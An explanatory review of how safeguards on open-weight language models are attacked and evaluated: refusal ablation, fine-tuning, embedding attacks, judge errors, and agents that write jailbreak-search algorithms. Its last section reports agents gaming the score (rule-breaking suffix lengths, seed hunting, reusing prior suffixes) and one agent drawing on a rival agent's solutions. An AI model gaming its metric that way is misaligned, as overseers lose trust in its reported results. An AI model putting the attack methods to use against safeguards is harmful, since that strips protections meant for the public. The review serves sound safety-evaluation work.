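Some developers train open models to withstand fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defenses in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and trains the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in opposing directions. An attacker who trains the model to be harmful therefore makes it worse at harmless tasks.

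Ablation avoids SEAM's trap because it involves no training on harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates on protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test set | SEAM, no attack | SEAM, ablation | TAR, no attack | TAR, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 96% | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | 1% | 93% | 29% | 33% |

These rates count a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the ablation worked on it, but an attacker wouldn't need that many. Five versions chosen in advance using other requests broke SEAM on 69%, 95% and 90% of the requests in the three test sets. Ablation lowered the SEAM model's general-knowledge score only slightly, from 63.0% to 61.5%.

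TAR's resistance is harder to judge because the paper gives conflicting success rates for ablation against it: 33% and 77% on HarmBench in different tables, and 26% and 83% on BeaverTails in different experiments. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

Adding training against ablation to TAR lowered the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 50.4% to 43.0% and of ablation attacks from 83% to 67%. Testing an open model only against fine-tuning would therefore miss much of the risk.

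### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a more ambitious test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly 0% without harming the model's general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately in cybersecurity.

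The biology scores rose, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser better. On a test of long answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it on that task.

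Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability that training could reveal. The training raised the model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, none of the models tested succeeded without hints.

To estimate how much risk the release would add, the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with existing models. For biology, they used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse, as an upper limit on what someone could get by jailbreaking o3. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below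 its "High" risk level, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had left out earlier. They warn against looking only at what each release adds, since a series of small increases could eventually produce a dangerous model. Their conclusion applies to gpt-oss and the models available in 2025, so a stronger model would need a new test.

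### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training and most unlearning methods leave knowledge in the weights for an attacker to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from some of the training data. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of documents. A milder version used a model to review some of the flagged documents and keep those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

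Filtering did not appear to harm the models' unrelated abilities. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had no effect on their hazardous knowledge, although it quickly undid a defense applied after training. Ablation should not restore missing facts either.

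An attacker can still supply the knowledge that filtering removes. The filtered models could answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit Breakers training reduced this ability, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. Filtering also seems to work better for specific scientific knowledge than for general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply.

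The filtering has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The hazardous-knowledge questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

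The number of training steps may also be a poor measure of resistance. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) changed how fast the filtered model learns without changing its answers. Attention scores depend on the product of two quantities, called a query and a key. If the query is 2 and the key is 3, multiplying the query by 4 and dividing the key by 4 gives 8 and 0.75, and the product is still 6. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to the sum of their squares. That sum has risen from 13 to about 65, so the same step now has about five times the effect.

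After 293 training steps, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. On new questions, which test knowledge better, it scored 54%, compared with 45.3% without rescaling and 60% for the unfiltered model. Rescaling closed more than half the gap. The experiment used only three runs per model and far fewer steps than the original attack. The result undermines claims based on learning speed, but does not show that filtering left the knowledge in place.

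Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) regularly interrupted training to increase the model's loss on some of the medical texts they had filtered out. An attacker then had to fine-tune a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold increase, but 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

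### The model and the system around it

Dombrowski and colleagues divide safeguards into four groups: limiting what a model can do, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs, and restricting who can use it. The first two are model-level safeguards, and the last two are system-level. System-level safeguards, which can include monitoring and account bans, work only while the developer runs the model.

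A white-box attack on the bare model bypasses every system-level safeguard, so its success rate can greatly overstate the risk from ordinary customers. For a single request,

chance of harm = chance that the outer layers miss it × chance that the model complies when they do

Suppose the filters miss 1 harmful request in 50 and the model complies with 1 in 100 of those, so 1 request in 5,000 succeeds. If an attack made the model comply every time, the filters would have to be 100 times better, missing only 1 request in 5,000, to give the same protection. White-box tests of a closed model are useful partly because they show how much protection the outer layers might have to provide alone. Those layers can fail too, and attackers without access to the weights have defeated layered safeguards.

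The results also matter if someone steals the weights, because the risk is then much the same as for an open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that open models can help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an attacker may learn something useful without stealing the weights.

Fine-tuning services fall between public and private weights, because customers can change a closed model's weights without seeing them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as from the open model Llama 2. It argues that restricting open models therefore does not fix the more fundamental weakness. But a company that runs a fine-tuning service can screen training data, limit the amount of training, test the resulting model and keep its input and output filters in place.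 These filters can't prevent changes to the weights, as *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes, but they can still block some of the harmful answers that result.

Limits on training can make a weak defense useful. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against an attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the score was at least 0.82 for every model they defended with Booster or a version of TAR. A fine-tuning service might be able to limit its customers' training steps and harmful data, though some attackers disguise harmful data to get it past the service's checks. Nobody can impose such limits on people who have downloaded the weights.

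The value of data filtering also depends on who controls the system. A filtered model can still use facts supplied in a prompt, which is a weakness in an open release. In a closed service, the company could use this ability to give vetted scientists access to a database of hazardous knowledge while withholding the database from everyone else.

### One result, read two ways

Suppose testers try many prompt attacks on a model and none succeeds, but ablation succeeds on 90% of harmful requests.

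If the developer plans to publish the weights, the relevant figure is the edited model's 90% compliance rate. One person can make the edit and share the result, and everyone who downloads that copy gets a model that rarely refuses. Fine-tuning might raise the rate further. The developer should next find out whether the edited model's answers are competent and whether they go beyond what existing open models provide. A 90% compliance rate may do little harm if the model never learned the hazardous material. But if its answers would help someone build a weapon, the 0% compliance rate under prompts doesn't justify releasing the weights.

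Now suppose the company keeps the weights private and uses a filter that catches 98% of harmful requests. Customers can't perform the ablation, so the result for prompts is more relevant, although it doesn't rule out a prompt the testers missed. If a customer found one that worked as well as ablation, and the filter still caught 98% of attempts, each try would have a 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% chance of success. Fifty tries would give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after three flagged requests would cut that to about 5% per account, but the attacker could open more accounts, and a prompt that gets past the model might also get past the filter more often.

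The company could reasonably offer this service while testing more prompts and improving the filter. It would also have good reason to guard the weights closely, because anyone who stole them could use the ablation to get harmful answers to 90% of requests.

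## How a flawed test misstates the strength of a safeguard

Attack success rates can guide a release decision only if the testers measured them well. A weak attack makes a safeguard look stronger than it is, and counting gibberish as a harmful answer makes it look weaker. Testers can rarely see either mistake in the final percentage, so someone has to check whether the attack's search was working and whether the outputs were harmful.

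### The dispute over circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are a defense that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that their activations on harmful text pointed at right angles to the original model's, while activations on harmless text stayed close to the original. The training took about 20 minutes on one data-center chip. The developers expected the defense to work against attacks they had not anticipated, because it targets the harmful answer rather than any particular way of eliciting it. The table gives some of the success rates they reported.

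| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The last row looked suspicious to Schwinn and Geisler (2024), who re-ran the test in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. The embedding attack had no limit on how far it could move the input vectors, and in other areas of machine learning, unlimited attacks of this kind succeed every time. They made three changes to the attack:

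1. They replaced ordinary gradient descent with the signed update that Schwinn and colleagues had found more stable. The original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, which scales each step. Schwinn and Geisler left that rate as it was.
2. They started the search from the embeddings of a meaningful sentence. The original attack started from a row of x's, and the models would produce the compliant opening and then write more x's.
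3. They generated 20 responses to each request in the course of the attack and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful.

| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New update rule and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, counting 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

The new update rule and starting point added no computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune them. These changes fixed a search that had been failing for reasons that had little to do with the defense. Counting 20 responses changes the measure from how often one answer is harmful to whether any of 20 is. The original paper's 80.4% for the unprotected Llama-3 didn't come from a count of 20 responses, so it should be compared with the 51.7% rather than the 100%. That comparison suggests that circuit breakers did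 make the attack harder, though far less than the developers had reported.

Counting 20 responses also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Schwinn and Geisler checked for such mistakes by reading some outputs themselves. In a random sample of 20, the judge had wrongly flagged one as harmful, though other responses to the same request were harmful. Of 20 outputs the judge had rated harmless, three were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the success rate.

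Their attack also reached 100% success on versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral without circuit breakers, so it can't show which model is safest. Both papers call embedding attacks "unrealistically strong", though Schwinn and Geisler apply that description only to testing proprietary models. They consider these attacks relevant mainly to open models, and otherwise useful as a sanity check on a defense's claims. The 100% success rate refuted the claim that circuit breakers withstand embedding attacks, but it did not show that prompts could break them. Nasr and colleagues later broke circuit breakers with adaptive prompt attacks.

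### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail because the gradients are uninformative, even if the model is as vulnerable as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a model's input is a single number x, and an attacker who starts at x = 0.32 wants to reduce the loss (x − 0.8)² to zero. The gradient is −0.96, so the attacker should increase x. Now the developer adds a step that rounds x to one decimal place before the model receives it. Numbers very close to 0.32 all round to 0.3, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays at 0.32. The model is still vulnerable, since x = 0.8 still gives a loss of zero.

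Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found this problem in seven of nine image-classifier defenses from one leading conference. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They describe three causes, each with its own remedy:

- Some defenses include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the full defense but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. In the example, ignoring the rounding gives a gradient of 2(0.3 − 0.8) = −1. Moving x by 0.1 takes it to 0.42, which rounds to 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16.
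- Some defenses change the input at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages gradients over many runs.
- Some defenses pass the input through a long loop of computation, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the loop.

Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masked gradients.

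| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One gradient step works better than many | A longer search should do at least as well, so it has probably got stuck |
| Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| An attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time | Without a limit, the attacker can replace the input with anything |
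| Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses | A directed search should do better than guessing |
| Raising the size limit doesn't raise the success rate | The larger set of attacks contains the smaller one |

A defense that shows none of these signs may still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* and criticize treating the list as conclusive. A tester can also plot the loss around an input. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) does this for an image defense and finds a loss surface so spiky that plain gradient descent was unlikely to succeed. Switching off the defense's randomness made the surface much smoother.

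The signs of a flawed test need some care when the target is a language model. The original circuit-breaker result fits the third sign, an unlimited attack that doesn't reach 100% success, since the attack stalled at about 10%. Schwinn and Geisler caution that the expectation of 100% may not transfer simply from image classifiers. However, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that free input vectors can produce any output from a standard transformer, which is a reason to expect 100% for language models too.

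The second sign is more ambiguous, because GCG searches over tokens, and gradients guide that search poorly even when the model has no defense. R2D2 shows this sign, since GCG failed against it and TAP usually succeeded, but masked gradients may not be the reason. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, suggest that R2D2 resists attacks that optimize for the target openings used in its training, while attacks like PAIR rely much less on those openings.

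### Tamper-resistant training

Uninformative gradients can also mislead an attacker who changes the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two defenses meant to survive fine-tuning, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise. The tested version of TAR is meant to stop fine-tuning from undoing the unlearning of hazardous biology. The retests used the developers' released models and, like the developers' own tests, attacked them only by fine-tuning.

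Changing the order of the training examples reversed some conclusions about RepNoise. The original test used a fixed order, while Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one.

TAR's developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the score before unlearning. A single run can easily miss an attack that works only sometimes. If an attack works with 40% of random orders of the fine-tuning data, one run has a 60% chance of missing it, and five runs have an 8% chance.

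Even with the same settings, a widely used training program broke both defenses more consistently than the developers' own code. Qi and colleagues examined why some attacks on TAR failed and found that the gradients were enormous in the first few steps. They suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before it could relearn anything. An attacker can avoid this by starting with smaller steps and increasing them gradually. When Qi and colleagues lengthened this warm-up and later shrank the steps again, the attack recovered most of the biology score every time. They had to understand how the defense worked to find this attack, and a list of standard settings might not have included it.

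Qi and colleagues also found that the format of the test questions could hide a model's knowledge. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions, the same as guessing, when the test took the most probable letter from A to D as the model's answer. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format, let it answer freely, and had GPT-4o or people identify the option it chose, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

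TAR's developers fixed that weakness in a second version, but the new model had other problems that a test of hazardous biology alone would have missed. It often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its answers to 100 such questions had an average perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original model. Its score on grade-school mathematics was 4.8%, down from 74.4%. It also complied with 18.8% of the general harmful requests in one test set, while the original model complied with 4.3%.

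Averaging over many attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's developers reported an average over 28 fine-tuning attacks, 20 of which were variations on training with the same biology dataset. Only two used LoRA, a method that largely broke the defense. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 30.6%, which makes the defense look successful, but an attacker would choose one of the two attacks that work.

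In response to these findings, the developers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), revised *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They confirmed that the order of examples mattered and found that a standard data-loading tool had overridden their random seeds, so their tests used only orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. Once they fixed this, TAR's protection was consistent for about 500 fine-tuning steps and varied from run to run after that. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". Over 26 attacks, the average biology score was 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model.

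This narrower claim is better supported, but it still relies on averages and covers only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning tests are incomplete because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. Kuo and colleagues found an example when they used ablation against a version of TAR meant to protect refusals.

### Small differences in setup

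The results of prompt attacks also depend on details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the chat template (the text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the rules for which tokens the attack may use, and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. If a paper reported 71% for a new defense and 85% for an old one, the difference could therefore come entirely from the setups.

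Without a system message, GCG's success rate fell to 47%. But in Arditi and colleagues' tests on Llama-2 7B, removing the refusal direction was far more successful without the system prompt. So a tester can't assume that a change in setup always helps the attacker.

If a model normally puts a space before its answer and the attack's target omits it, GCG has to overcome the high probability the model assigns to that space. Beyer and colleagues found that this could lower GCG's success rate on Llama 2 by 28%. The error is nearly invisible because software often strips such spaces before anyone reads the generated text. The researchers recommend comparing the model's output with the target token by token.

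The choice of target can also bias a comparison. Nearly all of GCG's targets begin with some version of "Sure, here". A model that usually starts helpful answers differently is harder to push toward that opening, so it appears more robust than it is.

### Attacks that only appear to succeed

Other mistakes exaggerate an attack's success. *Position* (2025) points out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. This especially affects tests of circuit breakers, which often turn a harmful answer into gibberish. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge wrongly flagged more outputs from models with circuit breakers than from other models. A tester who trusted that judge would underrate the defense.

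An attack may also force a compliant opening without getting a harmful answer. The model can write "Sure, here is how to pick a lock" and then refuse. The attack's loss is still low because it covers only the opening. Testers should therefore judge the complete response, up to the point where the model would normally stop.

Finally, an attack can succeed on an input that no user could send. When a suffix is converted to text, the tokenizer may split it into different tokens. The suffix may also contain special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn, which a chat service wouldn't accept from a user. Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used implementations of GCG often fail to exclude such inputs. They advise storing the attack as text at every step. The problem matters most for closed models, because someone who has a model's weights can skip the tokenizer and feed in token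 numbers directly.

### How reliable judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges' ratings of harm with people's. The researchers tested four open models with plain requests and four kinds of attack, then collected human ratings for 6,642 outputs that one judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of these (22%) as harmful. The paper gives 22% as the share rated harmless, apparently by mistake, since it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common.

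The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One judge was right on as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and on up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. For another judge, JailJudge, they measured AUROC on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. JailJudge's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

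These results probably make judges look worse than they are in everyday use, because the sample left out everything that StrongREJECT had labeled harmless, including plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But the remaining outputs are the ones that determine an attack success rate.

False alarms can change which attack looks strongest. The researchers correct for them with

corrected success rate = reported success rate × share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful

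Suppose the reported success rate is 90% for attack A and 60% for attack B, but only 30% of the outputs the judge flagged for A are harmful, compared with 70% for B. The corrected rates are 27% and 42%, so B is the stronger attack. Similarly, in one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one. This attack makes many random changes to a request and keeps the answer that the judge scores as most harmful.

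Collecting several flagged outputs per request makes the result more reliable. If each has a 30% chance of being harmful, at least one of five is harmful 83% of the time. But this assumes the judge's errors are independent, and a judge that wrongly flags one output for a request may well wrongly flag others.

Using more judges doesn't solve the problem either. On some requests, nearly all the judges in the study agreed on the wrong verdict. When three of the four misjudged an output, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time.

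Judges can also disagree in ways that distort comparisons between models. Beyer and colleagues had two common judges score 5.27 million outputs. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, although all four models were derived from Mistral 7B.

Judges miss harmful answers too. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Text designed to deceive the judge made some judges classify every harmful answer as safe. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that resistance to this kind of manipulation depends heavily on the judge model and the wording of its instructions.

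REINFORCE-GCG uses a judge during its search, so it may unintentionally exploit the judge's errors by finding text that the judge mistakes for harmful. JailJudge's lowest score, 0.48, was on this attack's outputs, compared with 0.64 on those of ordinary GCG. A defense can also benefit from a judge's errors. *Position* notes that an output filter that resembles the judge will block the answers the judge would flag, so the measured success rate can fall to almost zero even if harmful answers that both miss still get through.

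### What zero successes in 100 trials means

Even with a perfect judge, a small test leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose an attack fails on all 100 requests in a random sample. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^100. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

so the 95% upper limit is about 3%. A two-sided 95% interval, which Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting, has an upper end of 3.6%. They also give an example with 75 successes in 150 trials, where the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

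The 3% limit assumes independent trials and a judge that catches every harmful answer. Ten attempts on each of ten requests give less information than one attempt on each of 100 requests, because a request that fails once is likely to fail again. If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to about 6%.

The upper limit applies only to the attack that the testers ran, with the same settings, on requests from the same source. Suppose the original embedding attack on circuit breakers had failed on all 100 requests. The upper limit for that attack would have been 3%, but a better version of it could still have succeeded every time. Testing more requests would have given a more precise estimate for the original attack and no information about the better one. To learn about the worst case, a tester with limited resources should usually try another attack before running the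 same one on more requests.

Small samples can be enough when a safeguard fails badly, because distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 100% one doesn't take thousands of requests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger test sets would make research slower and more expensive, especially for universities.

### What a test report should state

A reader needs the following information to judge how far to trust a success rate:

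- The access the testers had. The report should list what they could read and change, which filters were active, and which system prompt, chat template and numerical precision they used, since each of these can change the result.
- The set of attacks. This includes attacks that failed and whether anyone adapted them to the defense. Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard withstands 500 steps of full fine-tuning but that nobody has tested it against LoRA or ablation.
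- The budget. Testers should give the computation, the number of queries and the number of outputs they scored for each request. They should also report success at several budgets, because a rate that was still rising when they stopped is not a good estimate of the worst case. GCG looks expensive partly because researchers usually run it for its full default length, although it can achieve much of its success in far fewer steps.
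- Restarts. The report should give the number of random seeds and starting points, the average result and the best one. The average describes a typical attempt, but an attacker can keep the best.
- Controls. Running the same attack on an unprotected model shows whether the attack works at all. A model that never learned the hazardous facts helps rule out answer forcing, and random changes of the same size show whether the search contributed anything. For a continuous attack, testers should also remove the size limit and investigate if the success rate stays below 100%.
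- Validation of the judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend reading about 100 outputs for each new attack or defense. The sample should include outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that the report can give both error rates. Testers should also publish the judge's instructions and results from a second judge.
- The effect on the model's abilities. For a defense, this means testing unrelated skills and checking how often the model refuses harmless requests. For an attack, it means checking whether the model can still give competent answers.

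## Who can run these tests, and with what access

Anyone who can download a small open model can run a published attack on it. Working out why an attack failed, or what its success means, is harder, and only specialists found the flaws in the original tests of circuit breakers and TAR. AI agents have begun to do parts of both jobs. Testers of a closed model also need the developer's permission to compute with its weights.

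### The work, task by task

A tester first has to run the model in a way that allows gradients to be computed. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needs 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 such chips, before counting the activations stored for the backward pass. A common setup for fine-tuning all the weights uses about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, their gradients and the optimizer state, which is about 6.5 terabytes, or 81 chips, for the largest Llama 3.

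Splitting a model across chips can introduce gradient errors that are hard to notice. Suppose the loss is 3x + 5y, and one chip handles 3x while another handles 5y. The correct gradient is (3, 5). If the second chip fails to send its part back, the attack receives (3, 0). The attack still runs and lowers the loss, but it never changes y, so the model looks more robust than it is. The tester can catch the error by raising y by 0.01 and running the model again. The loss rises by 0.05, whereas a gradient of (3, 0) implies no change.

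The tester next has to adapt the attack to the defense. Qi and colleagues, for example, lengthened the warm-up after seeing very large gradients in the first steps of fine-tuning TAR. The tester also has to diagnose failed runs, for instance by noticing that a model under attack is writing rows of x's. Finally, the tester has to choose controls, such as a model that never learned the hazardous facts, and decide what the result implies for the people who will use the model.

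| Task | What published tools provide | What they leave to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and differentiating a model | Standard software for models that fit on a few chips | Checking the gradients of a model split across many |
| Running known attacks | Code for dozens of methods, including automated removal of refusal | Choosing the settings and budget, and checking the code |
| Adapting an attack | Agents that rewrite and tune attacks to improve a score | Deciding what the score should measure |
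| Diagnosing a failure | Lists of warning signs | Finding the cause |
| Choosing controls | Benchmarks with some controls built in | Working out which other explanations are plausible |
| Interpreting the result | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Running a known attack on a small open model is therefore routine, though not foolproof, since even widely used implementations of GCG have flaws.

AI is also making the engineering faster. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much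 time either one saves over working without AI.

### Agents that rewrite attack algorithms

*Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, is the clearest example of AI agents taking over the third task in the table. The agents wrote the algorithms that search for adversarial suffixes, rather than writing jailbreak prompts themselves.

In the main setup, Claude Opus 4.6 had access to a computing cluster and a library of existing attacks with their results. It read the code and the scores so far, proposed a new variant, coded it, ran it on the cluster and used the result to plan the next attempt. The score was the average loss on a small set of training targets. The loop ran without supervision, but the researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started gaming the score. They then tested the best algorithms on targets the agent hadn't seen.

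One set of runs attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. In one of these runs, the agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query and cut the loss from 4.97 to 1.19 in 96 experiments. On 40 new queries, the best agent-written attack succeeded 32 times (80%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%), and the best of the 33 existing methods succeeded 19 times (47.5%, with an interval of about 33% to 63%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the paper's first version reported 40% for the agent's attack and at most 10% for four existing ones. Both figures rose sharply in the revision, which suggests they depend heavily on the setup.

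A second test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist prompt injection. The agents had developed their algorithms on other models, with the goal of making those models output random tokens. The best of these algorithms worked on all 50 test instructions, while the strongest existing method reached 82% even with automatically tuned settings. The generalization is impressive, but the goal was easy because the attack only had to make the model output one fixed word. Nasr and colleagues had already broken a defense of this type 96% of the time without gradients, although on different tasks.

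Most of the gains came from recombining methods that people had invented, and the agents did far worse without the library of existing methods. In the safeguard run, one of the agent's early attempts used TAO, which prefers token swaps whose direction matches the gradient, and reached a loss of 4.22. The next used MAC, which averages gradients over several steps, and reached 4.19. Merging the two and tuning the settings brought the loss down to 1.84. Gradually making the choice of swaps less random lowered it to 1.19. The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm. The closest the agents came to new ideas was a set of tricks for getting a stalled search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

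The results also depended on the agent. The table gives losses for forcing random tokens on Qwen-2.5-7B, where lower is better.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GPT-5.5, using a shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best existing method, tuned automatically | 1.70 | 2.45 |
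| The same method with default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The best agent-written algorithms didn't beat existing methods on every model. Averaged over five models, Claude's best had a loss of 1.85, against 2.51 for the best tuned existing method. On Llama-2-7B, however, the algorithm in the first row had a loss of 4.49, while GCG reached 4.15 with its default settings and 3.05 after tuning. Claude had developed its algorithms on Llama-2-7B and two other models, so unfamiliarity with the model doesn't explain the poor result. A tester who replaced GCG with the new algorithm would have weakened the attack on that model.

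### Shortcuts and how people caught them

In the first safeguard run, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions and began to game the score. It used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the one before. Searching for seeds cut the reported loss to 0.60, and reusing suffixes cut it to 0.03. These versions did not do well on new queries, so the held-out test revealed the gaming.

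GPT-5.5 found a subtler shortcut within eight attempts. The input was longer than the random text it had to make the model produce, so the agent put that text in the starting input. This broke no rule, and the resulting method had the lowest loss of all on new targets, so a held-out test of the same kind would have ranked it first. But it did worse than the tuned existing method on Meta-SecAlign. The researchers recognized the shortcut, excluded it from the main comparison and told the agent to stop using it.

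In another run, which gave the agent only GCG to work from, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was competing for the same chips. It looked at Claude's current solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and went back to a point before this happened, so that they wouldn't credit GPT-5.5 with Claude's ideas.

These failures matter for safeguard testing because the usual target, a low loss or a high judge score, is only a proxy for whether the model gives harmful help. Before believing a large improvement, people need to read the outputs and try a different task, not just different test items.

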